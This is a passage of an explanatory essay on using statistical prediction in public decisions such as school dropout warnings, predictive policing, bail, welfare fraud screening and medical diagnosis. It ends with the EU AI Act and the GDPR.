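Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. The state labelled 11 per cent of pupils high risk, so they looked at the 11 per cent whom each model rated most likely to drop out. Of those chosen by the full model, 61 per cent graduated, compared with 68 per cent of those chosen by the school-level model. They concluded that helping either group would raise the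 state's graduation rate by the same amount. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Perdomo called school-level prediction "much more actionable", and it can guide remedies, such as smaller classes, that individual scores cannot.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that help raises the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead prevents an eighth of dropouts, it adds 4.9 points in the group chosen by the full model and 4.0 in the group chosen by school, which makes choosing by school about a fifth less effective. The school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. The result also reflects how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, since five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

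The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023. In a letter to school districts, it described the withdrawal as a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. A dropout warning is meant to be performative, since a school that receives one is supposed to prevent the dropout. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions, which help make themselves true, from self-defeating ones, which help make themselves false.

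Their example of a self-fulfilling prediction is an employment office that predicts who will be out of work for a long time. Suppose 1,000 people each have a predicted risk of 60 per cent, and a training course would lower it to 40 per cent. The office decides that they are hopeless cases and gives the places to others. About 600 remain unemployed, as predicted, and the office concludes that its model is excellent. If they had taken the course, about 400 would have remained unemployed. Zezulka and Genin report that in Swiss data, high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most.

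A prediction can also be self-defeating. Suppose a school predicts a 40 per cent risk of dropping out for 100 pupils and 10 per cent for another 900. It helps the 100, and only ten of them drop out, so the dropout rate is now 10 per cent in both groups. The model's AUC, which would have been 0.62 without the help, falls to 0.50, no better than guessing. An auditor judging only by accuracy would scrap the school's model and keep the employment office's, although the school prevented 30 dropouts and the office left 200 more people unemployed.

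Acting on the pneumonia model's predictions would also have made them wrong, but by causing deaths. Those deaths would at least have revealed the mistake. When acting on a harmful prediction makes it come true, the outcome makes the prediction look correct.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction look more accurate. Suppose the employment office offers a group less training the higher its score, so that the group's actual rate of long-term unemployment is 20 per cent plus half the score. A score of 30 per cent leads to a rate of 35 per cent. Retrained on that result, the model gives a score of 35 per cent, which leads to a rate of 37.5 per cent, and so on, with the score and the rate both approaching 40 per cent. At 40 per cent the model is perfectly calibrated, but the group is worse off than at the start. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative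 prediction" in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call such a model stable. They proved that retraining converges on a stable model if, among other conditions, outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions. In the pneumonia example, outcomes respond too strongly, and the model switches back and forth for ever.

### Police patrols and crime records

The best-known argument about performative prediction concerns software that tells police where to patrol. It has three steps:

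1. The software sends more patrols to places with more recorded crime.
2. Officers on patrol record crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported.
3. The software uses these new records for its next forecast.

If police send more patrols to districts with more recorded arrests, a district that starts with more patrols will seem to have more and more crime, even if residents of other districts offend just as often. This adds a feedback loop to the problem of using arrests as a proxy for crime.

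In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial predictive policing system, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with census data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have concentrated patrols in a few largely non-White and poor areas. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac then simulated a 20 per cent increase in recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, its forecasts for those places rose further above those for the rest of the city.

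In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues modelled the loop as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, with one colour for district A and another for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If patrols are equally likely to find crime in both districts, the share of patrols in A settles at a level that depends on luck in the early draws. If patrols are even slightly more likely to find crime in A, its share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

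The shift towards A can take a long time. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. If patrols find crime on 60 per cent of visits to A and 30 per cent of visits to B, A's share reaches 90 per cent after about 1,600 visits, ignoring luck in the early draws. If the figure for B is 50 per cent, it takes about ten million visits. Discarding old records speeds this up. If the police keep only 1,000 balls, removing one at random for each one they add, the ten million visits fall to about 22,000.

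As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues proposed counting discoveries less in places that police visit more. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, for example, the police add a ball for only one in ten of the crimes they discover there, and for nine in ten of those they discover in B. With discovery rates of 60 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B, A's share of patrols then settles at about 55 per cent, in proportion to the rates.

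Both models assume that the records depend on where the police go. This is plausible for drug offences, which rarely have a victim who calls the police, but much less so for burglary or car theft. PredPol's makers said they did not use drug offences for this reason. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, but these reports can introduce another error. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2021 simulation based on Bogotá that if victims in some districts are less likely to report crimes, the software will send too few patrols there, even without feedback from arrests.

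The models also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, recorded crime may fall where the police go, making the forecast wrong. George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, reported in 2015 that in a Los Angeles trial, patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect.

Field evidence on bias is limited. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when officers had the algorithm's maps and days when they had the analysts' maps. They reported in 2018 that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but no more than expected given the higher crime there. This is evidence against a large immediate increase in bias. But the analysts also worked from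 police records, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. The trial was also not designed to track a feedback loop over years of retraining.

Evidence from Chicago gives some support to the loop's second step. The city's police kept a list of people they considered most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood compared 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. In 2016 they reported that those on the list were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One explanation is that detectives used the list to find suspects. Such arrests would enter the records police use to make later lists. However, the comparison was not randomised and did not test whether this happened.

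### Building experiments into the system

Defenders of prediction can reply that these problems are avoidable, since an agency can run randomised trials and estimate benefit as well as risk. New York's colleges did so and gained from it. When places are scarce, a trial may not reduce a programme's benefit. A lottery for the 100 places in the hospital's table would prevent about eight admissions on average, twice as many as choosing by risk, and would also produce the data needed to find the group that benefits most.

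A trial needs far more people to show who benefits from help than to show whether it works on average. Suppose 30 per cent of high-risk pupils drop out and a programme would lower this to 25 per cent. A trial with about 2,500 pupils would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would take about 40,000 pupils to detect that one half of them gains 2.5 points more than the other half. Wisconsin labels about 7,000 pupils in each grade as high risk, so a trial of that size would need nearly six years' worth of them, and the state would then have to wait more than four years for the last group to graduate.

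Some trials would be too dangerous to run. A hospital could not, for example, send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random. Agencies can instead estimate benefit from ordinary records by comparing similar people who did and did not get help, but this assumes that the records include everything that affected both who got help and how they fared. To test how much it matters when this assumption fails, Sharma and Wilder biased the estimates by removing cases from their trial data. Choosing whom to help by biased estimates of benefit often still worked better than choosing by risk, but only where the data would have supported accurate estimates without the bias.

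An agency can also make a small share of its decisions at random. Police who send one patrol in 20 to a randomly chosen street can learn about places the software ignores, though some of those patrols will go where little happens. A school that withholds scores for a random tenth of its pupils can measure the model's accuracy without its own response affecting the results, but those pupils may miss help they would have received.

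Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to a person under each available option. A caseworker would see, for example, that a jobseeker has a 60 per cent risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 40 per cent risk with it. Officials who disagree about whom to help first could argue from the same figures. An office with ten programmes would need 11 predictions for each person, one for each programme and one for no programme. Each prediction would have to be based on data about past jobseekers with similar features who had taken that option.

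## Whether predictions should decide what happens to people

An agency that knows what each of its programmes would do for each person must still decide how far predictions should determine who gets what. Wang and colleagues argue that it should be very reluctant to let them. They coined the term "predictive optimisation" for using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions.

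They illustrate the definition with four ways a college could select students. Predicting each applicant's first-year grades and admitting those with the highest predictions is predictive optimisation. The other three methods are not. A minimum test score involves no machine learning, a model trained to copy admissions officers' past decisions doesn't predict the future, and a model that ranks high schools by how their pupils do at college doesn't make decisions about individuals. Michigan's MiDAS also falls outside the definition because the agency wrote its rules by hand, as does PredPol because it scored places rather than people.

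### The argument against predictive optimisation

Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. Seven recurring flaws undermine those claims.
3. The flaws arise from steps that every such system involves, so new systems will probably have them too.
4. Nobody should exercise power over people on the strength of claims that are probably false.
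5. Therefore developers, and the organisations that use their systems, should have to justify a system against each flaw before using it.

Only the fourth step is purely moral, but some of the seven criticisms also mix facts with values:

| Criticism | What it says | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention and prediction | An accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision | Empirical |
| Target and construct | The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Empirical |
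| Distribution shift | The training data rarely match the conditions of use | Empirical |
| Limits to prediction | Nobody can predict many life outcomes accurately | Empirical, but how much accuracy is enough is a moral question |
| Disparate performance | Error rates differ between groups, and technical changes cannot remove the cause | Partly mathematical, partly moral |
| Contestability | People need a real chance to challenge a decision, and providing it uses up the savings | Mainly moral |
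| Goodhart's law | People change their behaviour to improve their scores | Empirical |

The criticism about groups relies on a mathematical result. Suppose a test has the same precision and recall in two groups with different base rates. In each group, its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, is

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

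If a prediction has 60 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall in two groups, its false positive rate is 40 per cent in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, but 10 per cent in a group with a base rate of 20 per cent. This effect of base rates explains much of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that many American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated as higher risk 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who were not arrested again, but only 23.5 per cent of White ones. The developer replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements can be true, and we cannot use mathematics to decide which kind of equality a court owes defendants.

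Being able to contest a prediction would matter even if the system were very accurate, because it could still be wrong about a particular person. Wang and colleagues report that errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and that defendants could not correct the data. They illustrate Goodhart's law with a plan to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant. The plan was rejected partly because it would have ranked patients higher if their kidneys failed young, which gave people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health.

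Wang and colleagues searched 387 news reports, papers, contest descriptions and web pages for real cases and found 47 candidates. They selected eight that had serious effects on many people, were still in use and had enough documentation. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, they also read over 100 papers and picked the seven criticisms because these challenged developers' claims. Their 2023 draft gives some evidence for every criticism of every system, but the evidence is concrete for only 22 of the 56 combinations. For the other 34 it is partial or circumstantial, such as research on a similar system. They attribute the weaker evidence mostly to developers' secrecy and a lack of research.

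This is good evidence that the flaws are common in important systems, but weaker evidence that nearly all such systems have them badly enough to fail. Wang and colleagues chose the systems for their importance, and the documentation they needed is easiest to find for systems that others have already criticised. Every system also has some distribution shift and an imperfect target, so a flaw alone does not show that a system does more harm than good.

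The 2023 draft called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues write instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". The change is mainly one of emphasis, since the draft had already used a similar phrase and both versions put the burden of proof on developers. But the new wording makes the thesis easier to test, because evidence can show whether a system is as accurate, fair and cheap as its developer promised, whereas legitimacy also depends on who authorised the system and what people are owed.

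Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. They also suggest replacements, including simple published criteria and lotteries among everyone who qualifies, though they consider lotteries a poor way to set bail. They concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms, so their case depends partly on how well people decide without a model.

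### Experts and statistical rules

People often predict badly. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. Grove and Meehl had already concluded, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that a mechanical method almost always equals or beats informal judgement.

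A rule has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts. Suppose the weight a parole officer gives each fact is the best possible on average but varies, so that two judgements of the same files made weeks apart correlate at only 0.64. If a rule using the officer's average weights correlates at 0.50 with the outcome, the officer's own judgements correlate at 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40. The officer would predict better by applying those average weights every time. Mullainathan, one of the economists who carried out the New York bail study, cites research showing that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that a single judge is inconsistent from day to day.

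Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If the formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the prediction. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, gives a real example of what can happen without such discretion. A home care assessment form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. But experts tend to find exceptions too often, and if they overrule a formula whenever a case feels unusual, they bring back the inconsistency that the formula removed.

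The same chapter rejects the comparison between a model and a lone expert. Banks, colleges and welfare agencies usually decide through bureaucracies, which have written criteria, give reasons and hear appeals because individual judgement is unreliable. A model that replaces these procedures may remove those protections along with the inconsistency. This is a fair objection to many uses of prediction, but it does not justify decisions that do depend on one official's impression.

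Meehl's evidence also supports simple rules. A checklist that adds points for a few features can be made public, and a person can check the sum. The studies support replacing unaided judgement with such a checklist much more directly than they support replacing the checklist with a complex model. Because the studies compare predictions with recorded outcomes, they do not resolve the objection that an arrest is a poor measure of crime.

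### Lay people against COMPAS

COMPAS seemed to be an exception to Meehl's finding. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that it draws on a questionnaire with 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents have been to prison, and gives a score from 1 to 10. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each short descriptions of 50 real defendants, listing their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its risk score uses only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire assesses defendants' needs.

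Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they had been right, gave them only a few highly relevant facts, and used a sample in which nearly half of the defendants were arrested again. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. For any new arrest and for arrest for a violent crime, the share of correct predictions was:

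| Who or what predicted | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People told the result after each answer | 64% | 83% |
| People not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

The original result held up under the original conditions. For violent crime, people without feedback did very badly because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. They made 40 mistakes per 100 defendants. Only 11 in 100 defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so at most 11 of the mistakes could have been missed arrests, and in at least 29 cases people must have wrongly expected an arrest. COMPAS's 89 per cent accuracy was no better than that of a rule that predicted no violent arrests at all.

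Rankings give a fairer comparison. In another data set, with a base rate of 9 per cent, Lin and colleagues gave both people and models ten extra facts about each defendant, on subjects such as work and drug use. The half of defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected in a random half. The riskiest half included 74 per cent when ranked by an established checklist and 80 per cent when ranked by a new statistical model. People had ranked defendants about as well as the models did when both had only a few facts, but the extra facts improved the model's ranking and barely improved people's.

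Judges are experienced and see the defendant, so results from online volunteers may not apply to them. But judges get little feedback on their predictions. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that people naturally but wrongly expect most recently violent people to be violent again. A statistical score can correct that mistake even if it is poor at distinguishing defendants who will be violent from those who won't.

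### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of what better predictions could achieve in court. It uses records of about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74 per cent of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released later missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss one.

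"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that if New York City detained as many defendants as its judges did, but chose them by predicted risk, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could detain 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates, which would cut the share of defendants in jail before trial from about 26 to about 15 per cent. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released missed court.

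Selective labels complicate the calculation, since outcomes are known only for released defendants. For their headline figures, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features, so the model might release some defendants who are riskier than it predicts.

A second calculation avoids most of this problem. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, so that every outcome was known. They then counted those the model rated riskiest as detained, until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's extra detentions would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' extra detentions did. This comparison is valid only if the two groups of judges had similar cases, which is plausible because the court assigned cases largely by schedule, and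 if lenient judges were no better than strict ones at spotting risks absent from the records. The model's advantage over judges therefore looks real, though its exact size is less certain.

The study assumes that the only goal is getting defendants to court. That was the goal New York law set for judges, but they may also have cared about violence or about a defendant's children. The researchers found that a model could improve on the judges' decisions for several kinds of crime at once while detaining fewer Black and Hispanic defendants, though they measured crime by arrests.

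The estimate also assumes that judges follow the ranking. In Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011, Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In another American jurisdiction, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. To get the estimated gains, a court would therefore have to restrict most judges' discretion, which makes the moral objections more pressing.

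Cities can also reduce missed court dates without detaining people. In two New York field studies published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders reduced missed dates by 13 to 21 per cent. The studies covered low-level offences, so the figures are not directly comparable with the bail estimate. But a city can send reminders to everyone without predicting who will miss court, and nobody goes to jail because of an unnecessary reminder.

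### Diagnosing an illness and forecasting a life

Machine learning has now shown a much larger advantage over experts in diagnosis than in bail decisions. In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20 per cent for a group of 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the doctors were generalists working without textbooks or colleagues.

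Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later compared a model with doctors under more realistic conditions and published the results in *Science*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the model again did better.

These results are not evidence about bail or dropping out of school. A patient with lupus already has it when the doctor asks. The disease leaves traces in the blood, and the system can order a test that soon shows whether the suspicion was right. Each test adds a feature and so reduces what was earlier called irreducible error. A court cannot order a test for a burglary that a defendant might commit in 18 months, and the cause, such as losing a job, may not have happened yet. Diagnosis also falls outside the definition of predictive optimisation, because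 it concerns the present.

Prediction and diagnosis sometimes overlap. Predicting which patients will deteriorate tonight is partly a diagnosis of how ill they are now, and better models may use information in doctors' notes that older scores left out. A hospital should test such a system on the decision it will support, including what staff do with the result, rather than dismiss it because models predict school grades badly.

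### When modest accuracy is worth having

A weak prediction can still be useful if the alternative is choosing at random. Suppose an agency wants to help the worst-off tenth of its clients but cannot identify them directly. It ranks clients by a prediction and helps as many as it has places for. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the share of the worst-off tenth that it reaches is:

| R² of the prediction | Places for 10% of clients | Places for 20% of clients |
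|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 70% |

If the agency has places for a tenth of its clients, predictions with an R² of only 0.05, typical of the harder outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, nearly double the number of badly off people it reaches. So predictions that are barely better than guessing for an individual can still improve a programme substantially. But an agency that already has an R² of 0.2 would have to raise it to about 0.5 to gain as much as it would from doubling its places. Nobody knows how to do that for most life outcomes, whereas the agency can double its places by paying for them.

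In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Juan Perdomo argues that an agency should compare what it gains from slightly better predictions with what it gains from slightly more places, and then compare the costs. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Perdomo applied this to long-term unemployment in Germany in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), and found that better prediction tends to be most valuable when an agency can predict almost nothing or is already close to perfect. Most systems are in between, where adding places is often the better investment, although improving prediction can be better if each place is expensive and the model is nearly free.

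An agency may not need individual predictions. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024), by Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, compares targeting people by individual prediction with helping everyone in the worst-off schools, neighbourhoods or hospitals. In the paper's model, individual predictions do better only if these units are fairly similar to one another and the budget is large. This fits the result from Wisconsin's segregated schools.

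All three papers are about decisions to offer help. Capacity means something different when a decision imposes a burden, because doubling the places in a jail means detaining twice as many people. Helping a client who would have managed alone wastes some money, but detaining a defendant who would have returned to court harms that person. The same modest R² can therefore be enough to justify sending a tutor but far too low to justify detaining someone.

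### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made one of the most careful attempts to build a fair model for a burdensome decision. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because its tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. That scandal involved an algorithm and led the government to resign in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's welfare caseworkers also made many mistakes. More than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and officials may have demanded bank records or visited people's homes in the process.

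The city designed a model called Smart Check to flag applications that needed investigation, hoping to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The model added up readable curves, like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts, assessed the risks to human rights and published a description. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Because Smart Check estimated whether an application was already faulty and advised staff, it was not predictive optimisation in the strict sense.

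Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, which recorded what caseworkers had looked for and found. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The first version of the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality.

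Whether this was unfair depends on the measure. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, the model flagged 44 per cent of non-Dutch people and 26 per cent of Dutch people. But 33 per cent of the non-Dutch people it flagged had been flagged wrongly, compared with 40 per cent of the Dutch people it flagged. As the formula above shows, the two measures point in opposite directions because the share of applications found to need investigation was higher among non-Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, so that the burden of mistaken investigations would be spread evenly.

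To do so, it gave less weight in training to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their correct ones, and did the opposite for Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality. But the model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that gap grew slightly.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already told the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some features in response but still piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

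Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It also found that the model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its earlier bias. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

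The journalists published their figures and methods, so their account is easier to check, but neither comparison with caseworkers is strong. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. The excess investigations probably occurred because the city had trained the model on data in which most applications were faulty. A higher cut-off could have corrected for that.

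The bias against women might even have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent difference means it wrongly flagged 40 men and 49 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance is an unlikely explanation. The pilot was too small to show that the model treated every group equally, which was what the city required.

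In November 2023 the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. The decision was close to what Wang and colleagues recommend, because the city accepted the burden of proof and stopped when it could not meet that burden. But it returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". Requiring proof only from the model protects the existing process, so a city should measure and try to correct the errors of both.

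Some objections would have remained even if the pilot had succeeded. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied. That model could have made as many mistakes, but a mistake would have meant an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Better procedures might not have gained the trust of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems.

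### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A police force may not use residents' debts and family background alone to predict who will commit burglary, but software that helps detectives assess the evidence against a suspect can be lawful.

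The Act classes many other systems as high-risk, including those that help decide on school admissions, hiring, credit and public benefits, and some that police and courts use. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of certain decisions. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here.

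The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law generally come with safeguards, such as a right to have a person review the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule simply by having someone else act on the score.

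These laws put part of the burden of proof where Wang and colleagues want it, but they do not require a developer to show that a model predicts better than a simple checklist, or an agency to show that the people it scores will be better off.
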